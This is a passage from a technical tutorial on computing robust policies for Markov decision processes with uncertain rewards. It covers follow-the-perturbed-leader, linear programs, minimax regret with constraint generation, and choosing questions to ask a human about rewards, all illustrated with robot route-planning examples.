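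The number of queries grows only polynomially, but it is still large because each new ellipsoid, drawn around half of the old one, is barely smaller. With 25 features and z there are 26 variables, and a cut through the centre reduces the volume by about 1.9%. Making the region ten times narrower in every direction then takes about 3,100 queries. Before answering each query, the algorithm has to test whether μ is achievable, which can require another ellipsoid search over the 25 weights that solves one MDP at each step. If that search takes about 2,900 steps, one more decimal place in the answer takes about nine million planning runs.

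Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact algorithm may need too much computation in practice, and their experiments use follow-the-perturbed-leader, an approximate method. To find the worst weights, they replace the ellipsoid method with an analytic-centre cutting-plane method, which keeps all earlier cuts and queries a point well inside the region that remains. Double oracle would also work, since it needs only an MDP solver and a routine that finds the worst consistent weights, but it isn't guaranteed to finish in few rounds.

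### Writing the expert's condition as a short list

If the expert's map is small enough to write down, its separation oracle is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues call an explicit description of the reward set extremely expensive, but a few extra variables are enough to replace its infinitely many conditions. Introduce a number V(s) for each state of the expert's map and require

V(s) ≥ w·φ(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every state and action.

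Any V that satisfies this is at least as high as the best policy's value in every state, and the lowest such V equals that value. The expert is therefore within ε of the best policy exactly when some V also satisfies Σ p₀(s)V(s) ≤ w·μ_E + ε. These inequalities are linear in w and V together, so they can be included in C and d in the linear program above. Each additional expert adds another block of such inequalities.

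The expert in Huang and colleagues' gridworld acts on a 10 by 10 map with four moves per cell, so the list has 401 inequalities, plus the limits on the weights. The 50 by 50 deployment map adds 10,000 visitation frequencies and 2,500 flow equations. In 2003, McMahan and colleagues' software took under a minute to solve the full linear program for their smallest test grid, which had 38,880 state-action pairs. The two programs have different constraints, so their running times may differ, but a problem of this size clearly doesn't need the ellipsoid method.

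### Which method to use

The first step is to fix every unseen weight at its lower limit and test whether the minima of the remaining weights are jointly consistent. If they are, one run of an ordinary planner is enough. If they aren't, and both the maps and the reward set fit in memory, the next option is to solve the linear program, including the inequalities for V if the evidence comes from an expert. If the program is too large but an MDP solver is fast, double oracle is a better fit, and it helps to track the gap between its bounds. Separation oracles are suitable when the program can access the expert's MDP only through a solver, and even then a practical cutting-plane method is better than the ellipsoid method.

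## Computing a maxmin policy with follow-the-perturbed-leader

Double oracle solves a small game in every round, and the ellipsoid method can need millions of planning runs. An approach that takes less computation is to have the robot and the imagined opponent play the game many times, each following a simple rule based on the other's past choices, and then average the robot's policies. Follow-the-perturbed-leader (FPL) is one such rule. Each round takes one planning run for the robot and one search by the opponent for the weights that are worst for the robot.

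### Playing the game repeatedly

In the earlier example, the robot chooses between a long route over dirt, worth −1.2, and a short route over two unseen cells, worth −0.4 + 2u, where u lies between −0.5 and 0. The maxmin policy is the long route. Suppose the robot starts with the short route and the opponent starts with u = 0, and each player then makes the choice that would have done best against all of the other's past choices.

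| Round | Short route's total against past u | Long route's total | Robot's choice | Opponent's choice of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | Short | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −1.2 | Short | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −2.4 | Short | −0.5 |
| 4 | −3.2 | −3.6 | Short | −0.5 |
| 5 | −4.6 | −4.8 | Short | −0.5 |
| 6 | −6.0 | −6.0 | Either | −0.5 |
| 7 | −7.4 | −7.2 | Long | −0.5 |

The opponent switches to −0.5 in round 2 and stays there, because the robot has already crossed unseen terrain. The robot doesn't switch to the long route until round 7, because the short route gained a lead of 0.8 in round 1 and that lead shrinks by only 0.2 per round.

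These early rounds make the average policy worse. If the robot switches to the long route in round 6, half of its first ten policies use the short route, and a random choice among the ten has a worst value of −1.3 instead of −1.2. After 100 rounds, the worst value is −1.21.

### Online regret

A player's online regret is the total that the best fixed choice would have earned, minus what the player earned. Decision regret instead compares one policy with the best policy under one reward. Over the ten rounds the robot earned −12.0. Its best fixed choice, taking the long route every time, would also have earned −12.0, so the robot's online regret is 0. The opponent tries to minimize the robot's total. Choosing u = −0.5 in every round would have lowered that total to −13.0, so the opponent's online regret is 1.0, or 0.1 per round.

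Low online regret on both sides implies a nearly optimal average policy. Let μ̄ be the average of the robot's feature counts, w̄ the average of the opponent's weights, and v the maxmin value. If the regrets per round are *a* for the robot and *b* for the opponent, then:

1. The worst value of μ̄ is the robot's average earnings minus *b*, by the definition of the opponent's regret.
2. Those average earnings are the best value that any policy has against w̄, minus *a*.
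3. The best value against w̄ is at least v, because w̄ is only one of the weight vectors the opponent could have chosen.

The average policy therefore guarantees a value of at least v − a − b. In the example this bound is −1.2 − 0 − 0.1 = −1.3, which equals the policy's worst value. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used low-regret play to solve games approximately and to give a simple proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem.

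### Why the players need noise

The rule in the example is follow-the-leader, or fictitious play. Its regret has no useful limit, because an opponent who can predict the next choice can exploit it. At the fork between lava and ice, such an opponent can put the penalty of 10 on whichever path the robot is about to take. The robot then loses 10 in every round, while the better of the two fixed paths would have lost at most 5 per round on average. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, point out that every deterministic rule has this weakness. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when both players follow the leader, their average strategies converge to a solution of the game. However, convergence can be very slow.

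FPL adds random noise to the past totals before choosing the best option, which makes its choices less predictable. James Hannan introduced a method of this kind in 1957. Kalai and Vempala later gave a much simpler analysis and extended the method to problems with many structured options, such as paths through a graph.

Their proof compares FPL with an imaginary player who already knows the current round's weights when choosing:

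1. Without noise, the imaginary player has no online regret. This follows by induction on the number of rounds.
2. If the noise for each feature lies between 0 and 1/δ, adding it costs the imaginary player at most D/δ in total, where D is the largest distance between two options (the sum of the absolute differences in their coordinates).
3. The real player's noisy total is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1/δ. The imaginary player's total lies in the same cube, shifted by the current round's weights. If the absolute values of those weights sum to at most A, the cubes overlap in at least a fraction 1 − δA of their volume, and wherever they overlap the two players choose alike.
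4. The real player therefore loses at most δRA more per round, where R limits how much one round can matter.

Over T rounds, the expected online regret is at most D/δ + δRAT. More noise (a smaller δ) raises the first term and lowers the second. The δ that minimizes the sum gives a bound of 2√(DRAT), so the bound on regret per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

Each player in this game responds to what the other has done, so the rewards a player faces aren't fixed in advance. *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader* (Hutter and Poland, 2005) shows that bounds on expected regret against a fixed sequence of rewards also hold against an opponent who adapts, provided that the player draws new noise in every round. If the player kept the same noise throughout, the opponent could work it out from past choices. The result also requires each player to learn the full outcome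 of every round, which is easy here because a program simulates both players.

Drawing new noise rules out Kalai and Vempala's "lazy" version, which reuses its noise so that the choice rarely changes. With Huang and colleagues' noise range, the lazy version would need about 71 planning runs for the robot in 5,000 rounds, instead of one per round. But its guarantee covers only opponents who ignore the player's random choices.

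### Too many policies for multiplicative weights

The best-known low-regret method, multiplicative weights, keeps a score for every option, lowers the score after each loss, and chooses options at random in proportion to their scores. Its regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of options. On the 50 by 50 map that logarithm is only about 3,500, but the method would still have to update a score for every deterministic policy in each round.

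FPL instead adds noise to the weight of each feature, so five features require five random numbers. The MDP solver then finds the best policy without listing the others. Huang and colleagues chose FPL for this reason.

The objection applies only to a player with too many options to list. Syed and Schapire's algorithm for apprenticeship learning uses multiplicative weights for the opponent, with one score per feature, and an MDP solver for the robot. The same arrangement suits a robot that considers a short list of sampled rewards. Kalai and Vempala also cite earlier work on paths through a graph that reproduces the choices of an exponential weighting method without listing every path. That approach needs a clever algorithm for each kind of problem, whereas FPL can use an existing solver.

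### Algorithm 3, line by line

The version that Huang and colleagues call Algorithm 3 works as follows for *k* features and T rounds:

1. **Set the noise.** Let δ = 1/(k√T), so the noise for each feature lies between 0 and k√T. For k = 5 and T = 5,000 the upper end is 354.
2. **Choose a starting policy and starting weights arbitrarily.** As printed, the loop begins at round 1 and immediately replaces both, so the noise alone determines the robot's first policy.
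3. **Choose the robot's policy.** Draw a noise vector p_t and add it to the sum of the opponent's past weights. Give the MDP solver the reward (w₁ + … + w_{t−1} + p_t)·φ(s). It returns the best policy π_t and its feature counts μ_t.
4. **Choose the opponent's weights.** Draw a separate noise vector q_t and find the consistent weights w_t that minimise w·(μ₁ + … + μ_{t−1} + q_t). (The printed sum repeats μ_t, an obvious slip for μ_i.)
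5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4 for T rounds.** The output is the average of the policies, (π₁ + … + π_T)/T.

The opponent's step minimises a linear function over the consistent reward set. Huang and colleagues use their cutting-plane method for this, but a linear program also works if the expert's map is small.

Both players choose using only past rounds. The lecture notes *Zero-sum Game + Boosting* describe a variant in which one player replies to the other's current mixture of options and so never has positive regret. That variant doesn't combine directly with FPL, which produces one randomly chosen policy per round instead of a mixture. An opponent who replied to that policy would know the robot's random draw, so the limit on the robot's regret would no longer hold.

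To carry out the average, the robot draws a round number at random before setting off and follows that round's policy, or it uses the equivalent stationary policy. The program should compute the stationary policy by averaging visitation frequencies, which give no weight to actions in cells that a policy never reaches. Averaging the action probabilities cell by cell would include those actions. In the six-cell grid, for example, the policy that takes the direct route never visits the bottom row, but the solver may still have assigned it the action "up" in the bottom left cell. If we averaged the action probabilities of that policy and the detour, a robot that set off on the detour would turn back half the time.

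### The two routes with noise

With noise, the early rounds last much longer than in the first example. Run Algorithm 3 on the two routes for 5,000 rounds with two features, dirt and unseen terrain. The noise for each then lies between 0 and 141. The opponent always chooses u = −0.5, because the counts plus their noise can't be negative. In round *t*, the short route's noisy total exceeds the long route's by

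2p_u − 8p_d − 0.2(t − 1),

where p_u and p_d are the noise for unseen terrain and dirt. In round 1 the robot takes the short route with probability 1/8. The probability then falls, but it doesn't reach zero until after round 1,415. On average, the robot takes the short route in about 59 of the 5,000 rounds. The worst value of the average policy is then about 0.002 below the maxmin value.

Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds in their gridworld and averaged only the policies from the last 2,500. They don't explain why, but on the two routes this removes the problem completely, because all of the roughly 59 short-route policies come from the first half of the rounds. Their theorem covers only the average over all rounds, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the average over the last 2,500.

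A program can check any average with the lower and upper bounds that double oracle uses. Computing them takes one more minimisation and one more planning run. After the ten rounds without noise, the bounds are −1.3 and −1.2.

The robot can still cross unseen terrain often when the gap between the bounds is small. Suppose the lower limit on u is −0.401, so the short route's worst case is only 0.002 worse than the long route's. Without noise, the robot takes about 400 rounds to switch to the long route, and after 1,000 rounds the average policy still takes the short route 40% of the time. Its worst value is only 0.0008 below the maxmin value. Checking that the robot avoids unseen terrain therefore requires looking at the routes as well as the bounds.

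The noise can also favour long routes. It is never negative, so it makes every cell more attractive, and a long route crosses more cells. As a result, the solver picks the short route only one time in eight in round 1. If the robot can stand still, the solver may even return a policy that waits on a terrain with a high noise draw instead of going to the target. With k = 5 and T = 5,000, the noise averages 177 per feature, whereas 100 rounds of a terrain weight of −0.5 add up to only −50. Kalai and Vempala describe a related problem with shortest paths, where noise can make the cost of a loop negative, and suggest adding a large pretend cost to every edge at the start. For a robot, the equivalent is a large pretend penalty on every terrain.

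### The guarantee

By Theorem 2 of Huang and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the average policy's worst value is at least the maxmin value minus

k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ξ))/√T.

The proof treats each player in turn. Once the opponent's noise is fixed, the opponent becomes a definite rule that responds to the robot's past policies, so the FPL guarantee for adaptive opponents applies to the robot. The same argument with the roles exchanged applies to the opponent. With probability at least 1 − ξ, each player's total regret is at most

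B = k²√T + 2k²√T + 2k²√(T ln(1/ξ)).

The first term is the loss from not knowing the current round, the second is the loss from the noise, and the third accounts for unlucky random draws. Both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − 2ξ. By the earlier argument about averages, the policy then falls short by at most 2B/T, which is the stated error.

For k = 5, T = 5,000 and ξ = 0.05, the error is 25 × 12.92/70.7, or about 4.6, with a probability of 90%. The proof assumes that every weight lies between −1 and 1 and that no feature count exceeds 1. With the gridworld's discount factor of 0.95, a count can reach 20, so we must multiply all counts by 0.05. Each cell has exactly one terrain type, so the rescaled counts sum to at most 1, and every policy is worth between −1 and 1. Two policies can therefore differ by at most 2, so any policy is guaranteed to be within 4.6 of the best.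 The error doesn't fall below 2 until about 26,000 rounds, and an error of 0.1 takes about 10 million.

Much of this comes from loose constants. The proof allows a policy's value to be as large as k² = 25, although it can't exceed 1 with terrain features. Kalai and Vempala's formula 2√(DRAT) gives a tighter bound. D is at most 2 for the robot and 10 for the opponent, and A is at most 5 for the robot and 1 for the opponent. Taking R = 2 for both, because values can differ by 2 in a round, each player's expected regret is at most 2√(20T). The expected error is then at most 0.25 after 5,000 rounds and 0.1 after 32,000. This bound requires less noise than Algorithm 3 uses. For 5,000 rounds, the upper end of the noise is 158 for the robot and 32 for the opponent, instead of 354 for both. The bound applies to the average error over many runs of the algorithm, whereas Theorem 2 covers a single run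 with high probability.

Even the better figure is too weak for the gridworld. Converting it to the original units means multiplying by 20 for the discount factor and by 10 for the target's reward of 10, so 0.25 becomes about 50, whereas the penalty for stepping on the worst known terrain is 0.5. If FPL finds good policies in the gridworld in 5,000 rounds, these maps must be much easier than the worst case the theorem allows.

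### Running time

Huang and colleagues report that on a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, the algorithm "appears to converge" after 325 rounds and 3,324 seconds, averaged over 20 trials on an ordinary desktop computer. That is about 10 seconds per round, so 5,000 rounds at the same speed would take 14 hours. For 25 features, Theorem 2 requires about 6.5 billion rounds for an error of 0.1, which would take roughly 2,100 years on that computer.

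The reported convergence is encouraging, but we can't tell how close the policies were to the maxmin policy, because Huang and colleagues don't say what they counted as convergence or give the gap between the two bounds. A policy can stop changing and still be wrong, as it did in the first example when the robot chose the short route in rounds 2 to 5.

Planning time also grew with the size of the map, roughly as *n*^1.5 in the reported tests, where *n* is presumably the number of cells. Planning on a map with ten times as many cells would therefore take about 32 times as long. The time spent on the cutting-plane search for the opponent's weights grew roughly with the square of the number of features.

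FPL therefore makes most sense when the known weights restrict each other, the linear program is too large, and the MDP solver is fast. Even then, double oracle is worth trying first because it needs the same two routines and often finishes in far fewer rounds.

### Approximate solvers

For large or continuous problems, the solver may return only a nearly optimal policy. Approximation guarantees stated as a ratio are of little use here. If the solver's loss is within a factor α of the best, Kalai and Vempala can in general guarantee only a factor of about α^T over T rounds. With α = 1.01 and 5,000 rounds, that factor is about 4 × 10^21.

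Huang and colleagues instead assume a solver whose error is at most a chosen bound and whose running time grows polynomially as that bound shrinks. Their Theorem 5 covers the case where only the robot's planning is approximate. If each plan is within *c* of the best for the accumulated reward, the guarantee weakens by 2*c*. This requirement gets stricter over the rounds, because the accumulated reward keeps growing while *c* stays the same. With *c* = 0.1, the plan in round 5,000 must be within 0.1 of the best for the total reward from 5,000 rounds, which is an error of 0.00002 per round.

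Theorem 6 covers the harder case in which the program also uses the approximate solver to check which rewards are consistent with the expert. The solver may fail to find a policy that beats the expert by more than ε, so the program may accept weights outside the consistent set, and the accepted weights may not form a convex set. Huang and colleagues show that if the solver's error is at most η, multiplying the accepted weights by ε/(ε + η) puts them in the consistent set. The guarantee then weakens by 4c in total.

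The solver must be extremely accurate. With k = 5, T = 5,000, ε = 0.5 and c = 0.1, its error in the consistency test can be at most 0.0000002. If the expert is perfect (ε = 0), the permitted error is 0, so the result requires an exact solver. The rescaling also reduces the target's weight, so it doesn't work as stated if the designer has fixed that weight at 10. The theorems don't apply to solvers without a guaranteed limit on their error, which include most reinforcement learning methods.

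### Rewards that really change

FPL has another use in MDPs that is easy to confuse with this one. *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback* (Dai, Luo and Chen, 2022) studies an agent that acts in the real environment for K episodes while the losses change between episodes. The agent observes losses only for the states and actions it tries. When the transitions are known, its online regret grows as H^(3/2)√(SAK), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

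That regret consists of real losses that the agent incurs as it learns, so an agent like the one Dai and colleagues study would learn the loss from lava by driving into it. In Algorithm 3, the rounds run inside a computer, the true reward never changes, and the robot sets off only after the averaging is complete. The guarantee from Dai and colleagues also assumes that the sequence of losses is fixed before the first episode, so it wouldn't directly cover an opponent who responds to the robot.

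Their comparison with other methods still helps in choosing an algorithm. The main alternative to FPL in these problems is online mirror descent, which updates the visitation frequencies directly and solves a convex optimisation problem in each round. Its best regret bound in this setting is lower than FPL's by a factor of √H, but Dai and colleagues consider FPL easier to implement because it needs only a planner. A 2021 FPL algorithm they mention loses this advantage because it adds independent noise to every policy instead of to the losses of states and actions.

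More recent no-regret methods also address uncertain transitions. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (2023) sets a policy player against an environment player and allows each to use a different online learning method. Uncertain transitions make the problem harder because the policy's value is not a linear function of them. The policy player therefore can't summarise the environment player's past choices by adding them up, as it can with rewards.

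*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies several agents that learn by acting in one environment but must do well even if its transitions change. To prove a lower bound on their regret, it constructs an example with a bad state that the agents never reach during learning. The example has two versions that produce the same experience, so any algorithm learns the same policy in both.

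## Computing minimax regret and asking about the rewards that matter

Under maxmin, a program finds a policy's worst case by minimising w·μ, which is linear in the weights w. Under decision regret, the benchmark policy changes with the reward, so the program has to maximise w·ν − w·μ over both w and the feature counts ν of a rival policy. This problem is hard because the term w·ν multiplies two unknowns.

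Finding the reward that maximizes the robot's regret is difficult because each rival policy has its own worst reward, and there are as many possible rivals as deterministic policies. For a fixed rival, it would be easy. If the weights lie in a box, the worst reward sets a weight to its upper limit when the rival collects more of that feature than the robot, and to its lower limit when the robot collects more.

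Computing the minimax regret policy is NP-hard even if only the rewards are unknown, according to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012). The standard source for this result is *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009). Nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. A maxmin policy for the same kind of reward set can be computed by solving one linear program.

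### When only a few weights are unknown

The hardness matters when many rewards are unknown. The best achievable value is a maximum of linear functions of w, so it is convex in w, and a policy's largest regret occurs at a corner of the reward set. Regan and Boutilier use this fact but don't list the corners, because in their problems each action in each state has its own unknown reward, and a box with just 50 unknown rewards has 2^50 corners, about 10^15.

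Terrain types are far fewer. If one unseen weight is unknown and the rest are fixed, there are two corners. Five unknown weights give 32. For each corner w_i, a program can run the planner once to find the best value V*(w_i), and then solve one linear program:

- minimise δ
- subject to V*(w_i) − w_i·μ ≤ δ for every corner,
- and the flow condition on visitation frequencies.

This method is exact and probably the one to use for a handful of terrains. It becomes impractical at around 25 unknown weights, which would take about 34 million planning runs.

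The linear program may return a randomised policy. Requiring a deterministic one can make the problem hard to solve even when the list is short. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding the best deterministic policy for a finite list of MDPs is NP-hard. Their MDPs may differ in transitions as well as rewards.

### Why planning backwards fails

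Ordinary planners work backwards from the goal, one step at a time. This can fail badly when minimizing maximum regret. For example, suppose a robot faces two junctions. At the first, it can cross ice, take a long dirt road with reward −3, or drive on to the second junction for a reward of 0. At the second, it can cross lava or take a dirt track with reward −2. The rewards for ice and lava each lie between −10 and 0, independently of each other, and there is no discounting.

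The dirt track's largest regret is 2, which occurs if ice or lava is harmless. The long road is worth 1 less under every reward, so its largest regret is 3. A step-by-step planner instead adds up the largest loss at each junction:

1. At the first junction, driving on loses 2 if ice is worth 0 and lava −10, because the best that remains is the dirt track.
2. At the second junction, the dirt track loses 2 if lava is worth 0.

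The total is 4, so the planner takes the long road, although the dirt track is better under every possible reward. The calculation used −10 for lava at one junction and 0 at the other. Regan and Boutilier reject this way of splitting the problem because it gives the opponent too much power.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) plan step by step with uncertain costs and transitions in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They claim that the result is exact if the uncertainties are independent. This seems too strong, because the two-junction map meets that condition and the result there isn't exact. Their variant for linked uncertainties makes the opponent keep one model for *n* steps at a time, and *n* = 2 would fix the example. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove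 that when transitions are uncertain, minimising the largest regret is NP-hard in general, even if the uncertainties are independent.

### Constraint generation

When there are too many corners to list, Regan and Boutilier build up a short list of the ones that matter. Each entry is a pair made of a reward and a rival policy. The method resembles double oracle, but here the opponent picks both a reward and a rival:

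1. Start with any policy.
2. Solve the subproblem: find the reward and rival that give the current policy its largest regret. No minimax regret policy can have a larger one, so this is an upper bound.
3. Add the pair to the list.
4. Solve the master problem: find the policy whose largest regret over the listed pairs is smallest. Since the opponent can use only the list, this value is a lower bound.
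5. Return to step 2, and stop once the subproblem finds no regret larger than the master problem's value.

Take the earlier choice between a long route worth −1.2 and a short route worth −0.4 + 2u, with u between −0.5 and 0:

| Round | Probability of the short route | Lower bound | Largest regret | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | 0.2 | u = −0.5, long route |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | u = 0, short route |
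| 3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | None |

The policy in round 2 is worse than the one in round 1, so a program that has to stop early should return the best policy it has found so far, which may not be the latest.

The master problem is an ordinary linear program. Nearly all the computing time goes into the subproblem, which Regan and Boutilier write as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let I_a(s) be 1 if the rival takes action *a* in state *s* and 0 otherwise. Let V(s) be the rival's value from state *s*, and let Q(s,a) be its value if it takes action *a* first. The program maximises the rival's value minus the robot's, and the constraint that ties V to the rival's actions has the form

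V(s) ≤ Q(s,a) + M_a(s) × (1 − I_a(s)).

For the action that the rival takes, the last term vanishes and V(s) can't exceed Q(s,a). For any other action, M_a(s) is large enough to make the constraint irrelevant. Regan and Boutilier set M_a(s) to the best value the state could have with every reward at its upper limit, minus the worst value the action could have with every reward at its lower limit. A tight M_a(s) helps the solver. The exact method needs one integer variable for each action in each state, so Regan and Boutilier find it feasible only for small MDPs.

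Their approximation drops the whole-number requirement, which turns the subproblem into a linear program but makes V unreliable. If the rival "half takes" each of two actions, V(s) can exceed both of their values by half of M. The reward that the program picks is still in the consistent set, so planning for it gives a real rival and a real regret, though that regret may be smaller than the maximum. In tests on random MDPs, the error in minimax regret was well under 10% on average, and the error in the subproblem didn't grow with the number of states.

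The approximation loses the guarantee, because the method may stop while some reward it missed gives the policy a larger regret. It can therefore underestimate the policy's maximum regret. Solving the subproblem exactly once, for the final policy, would show whether this has happened. If even that takes too long, the maximum of the relaxed program is an upper bound on the regret, since dropping a requirement cannot lower a maximum, but this bound may be loose.

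Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between finding the best rival for a fixed reward and finding the worst reward for that rival. This search can get stuck. Suppose the robot takes each route with probability 1/2 and the search starts from u = −0.5. The best rival is the long route, and the worst reward for that rival is again u = −0.5, so the search stops at a regret of 0.1, even though the regret at u = 0 is 0.4. Starting from several rewards would reduce this risk, but they found that the relaxation performed just as well.

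### Policies that can be best

The rival in the regret formula is always a best policy for some consistent reward. Oh and Kim call a policy nondominated if it is strictly better than every other policy under at least one consistent reward, and only these policies need to go on the list of rivals. Both routes in the example are nondominated. A third route over eight dirt cells and one unseen cell wouldn't be, because its value, −0.8 + u, is the average of the other two routes' values, so one of them always does at least as well.

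The subproblem no longer needs integer variables if we have a complete list of nondominated policies, but compiling that list is hard. For each rival policy on the list, a linear program finds the reward that maximizes regret, and we then choose the rival that gives the largest regret.

Oh and Kim's geometric traversal treats the reward set as a map divided into regions, one for each nondominated policy. It works as follows:

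1. Pick any consistent reward and compute its best policy.
2. Work out the region of rewards for which this policy stays best. The conditions are linear, with one inequality for each action in each state.
3. For each boundary of the region, use a linear program to find a reward just across it, and compute the best policy there.
4. If that policy is new, add it to the list and explore its region in the same way.

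In the six-cell grid, with a lava weight between −10 and 10, the traversal finds three regions, with boundaries at −5.32 and 1. Of the 1,024 policies, only the detour, the direct route and staying in the lava need to go on the list.

The traversal's running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. An earlier algorithm by Regan and Boutilier, πWitness, compares each candidate with the whole list found so far, so it slows down as the list grows. Oh and Kim also tested an approximate version that follows random straight lines through the reward set. They used random MDPs with five actions and stopped each run after 20 minutes:

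| States | Unknown reward dimensions | Nondominated policies | Traversal, error below 5% | πWitness, error below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 30.5 | 0.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 | 3 | 716.4 | 3.25 s | 108.9 s |
| 64 | 3 | 1,252.2 | 22.0 s | 356.8 s |
| 64 | 4 | 10,696.8 | 26.1 s | 243.1 s |

The figures are averages over 5 to 10 random problems of each size. In the last row, the traversal collected about 730 policies to reach this error, while πWitness collected only 72 because it has a rule for choosing the more useful policies first. Oh and Kim leave such a rule for the traversal to future work.

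The fourth dimension raised the number of policies more than eightfold. A box in four dimensions has 16 corners, so if the reward set is a box, checking the corners takes far less work than listing 10,697 policies. Listing the policies makes more sense when an expert's demonstrations have cut the set into a shape with very many corners. The list can also be reused if a person's answers shrink the reward set, because it already contains every policy that is best for some remaining reward.

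### Two rules for choosing a question

Computing a minimax regret policy also produces a rival policy and a reward under which its regret is largest. Regan and Boutilier use them to decide what to ask. Their basic question is the bound query: "Is the reward of action *a* in state *s* at least *b*?" If *b* is halfway between the current limits on that reward, either answer halves the range.

People find it hard to put numbers on their preferences, but Regan and Boutilier point out that they can instead be asked to choose between a sure thing and a gamble. Suppose Alice knows that gravel is worth 0 and mud −0.5. If she would rather have the robot cross one unfamiliar cell than cross either gravel or mud with equal probability, the unfamiliar cell is worth at least −0.25.

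That leaves the choice of which reward to ask about. Let Δ(s,a) be the gap between the upper and lower limits of a reward. Regan and Boutilier compare two rules:

- **Halve largest gap** picks the reward with the largest Δ(s,a).
- **Current solution** picks the reward with the largest value of Δ(s,a) × f(s,a) or Δ(s,a) × g(s,a), where f and g are the visitation frequencies of the robot's policy and the rival.

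The second rule ignores any reward that neither policy collects, however uncertain that reward is. The obvious way to adapt the rule to terrain weights is to replace the visitation frequencies with feature counts.

The experiments tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A program drew the true rewards and answered the questions truthfully. With minimax regret policies and the current-solution rule, the largest possible regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the later ones served to prove it.

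At the end, the combined length of all the reward ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. The gap rule reduced it to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly because the extra information about rewards was less useful for choosing a policy.

The second test was closer to a real application. Two servers share three units of computing resources, demand on each server varies between three levels, and nobody has a simple formula for what the resources are worth to a server. The model has 90 states and 10 actions, which gives 900 reward entries. With the relaxed subproblem, each regret computation took under 3 seconds. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 106 different entries, or 12% of the total. When the program used maxmin policies to choose its questions, they covered just over 68%.

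Maxmin did worse in the random MDPs as well. Except in the early stages, regret-driven questions led to policies with a better worst case than maxmin-driven questions did, even though maxmin policies optimise the worst case. A likely reason is that maxmin produces no competing policy. The program can weight the gaps only by the states its own cautious policy visits, so it learns little about the states that policy avoids.

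The simulations used perfect answers, but people are less precise. The program asked up to eight questions about a single reward, enough to narrow its range to 1/256 of the original width. Few people could tell reliably whether a patch of ground is worth −3.91 or −3.87. A wrong answer also permanently removes the true reward from the set. Regan and Boutilier allow for "I'm not sure" by keeping the reward within a small distance of the number asked about, and they leave a fuller treatment of noisy answers to later work. They also warn that people may confuse a state's reward with its value. For example, Alice might call a patch of lava good because the target lies just behind it.

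### One question about the short route

For unseen terrain, the current-solution rule comes down to asking about it only if the robot's route or the rival's route crosses it. In the example with two routes, the minimax regret policy takes the short route with probability 0.8, so its expected count of unseen cells is 1.6. The weights of the other terrains are known and have a gap of zero. The only useful question is therefore about u, and the midpoint of its range is −0.25:

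- If Alice says that u is at least −0.25, the short route is best under every remaining reward. The regret is 0 and the robot can go.
- If she says that u is lower, the long route could still be worse by 0.3 (near u = −0.25) or better by 0.2 (at u = −0.5). The robot now takes the short route with probability 0.6, and the largest expected regret falls from 0.16 to 0.12.

In the second case the program asks about −0.375, and so on. If every u between −0.5 and 0 is equally likely, it needs two questions on average. One question at −0.4, where the two routes are equally good, would always be enough to choose between them. The midpoint rule needs more questions if the range is wide. With a lower limit of −10 and a true u of −0.1, it takes five questions to reach the same decision.

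It would be even simpler to ask Alice which of the two routes she would take. Regan and Boutilier mention comparisons of policies and trajectories as alternatives. They expect whole policies to be hard for people to compare and trajectories to contain irrelevant detail, so they suggest showing counts of the events that matter. Two routes that differ by eight cells of dirt and two cells of something strange seem easy enough to compare. From Alice's answer, the robot also learns whether u is above or below −0.4, which it can use on other maps.

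We now add a pond of ice that neither route crosses, with a reward between −10 and 0. Under the gap rule, the first five questions are about the ice, after which its reward range is narrower than that of u. Under the current-solution rule, we never ask about the ice.

A maxmin robot has the opposite problem. It takes the long route, which crosses no unseen cells, so the current-solution rule gives every reward a score of zero. The robot therefore asks nothing and takes the long route on every trip, even if the unseen cells are harmless. Under regret, the rival crosses the cells that the robot avoids, so a cell that might have a large reward can be added to the list of questions. This works only if the upper limit on that cell's reward is high enough for the rival to go there.

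### Deploy or ask first

Lazzati and Metelli offer a number for deciding when to stop asking. Let x be the decision, R the consistent reward set, and L(r,x) the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. The uninformativeness of the feedback is

min over x of [ max over r in R of L(r,x) ].

Uninformativeness is the loss that even the most careful decision can't rule out. If the decision is a policy and the loss is its regret, uninformativeness is the minimax regret. The user sets a tolerable loss in advance. If uninformativeness is below that limit, the robot can proceed. Otherwise, someone has to supply more information or accept a weaker guarantee.

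In the route example, minimax regret is 0.16 before the first question and either 0 or 0.12 afterwards. If the user tolerates a regret of 0.15, the robot should therefore ask one question and then set off, whatever the answer. If the robot has to choose a route without randomising, minimax regret starts at 0.2 and stays there after an unfavourable answer, so the robot would then have to ask again.

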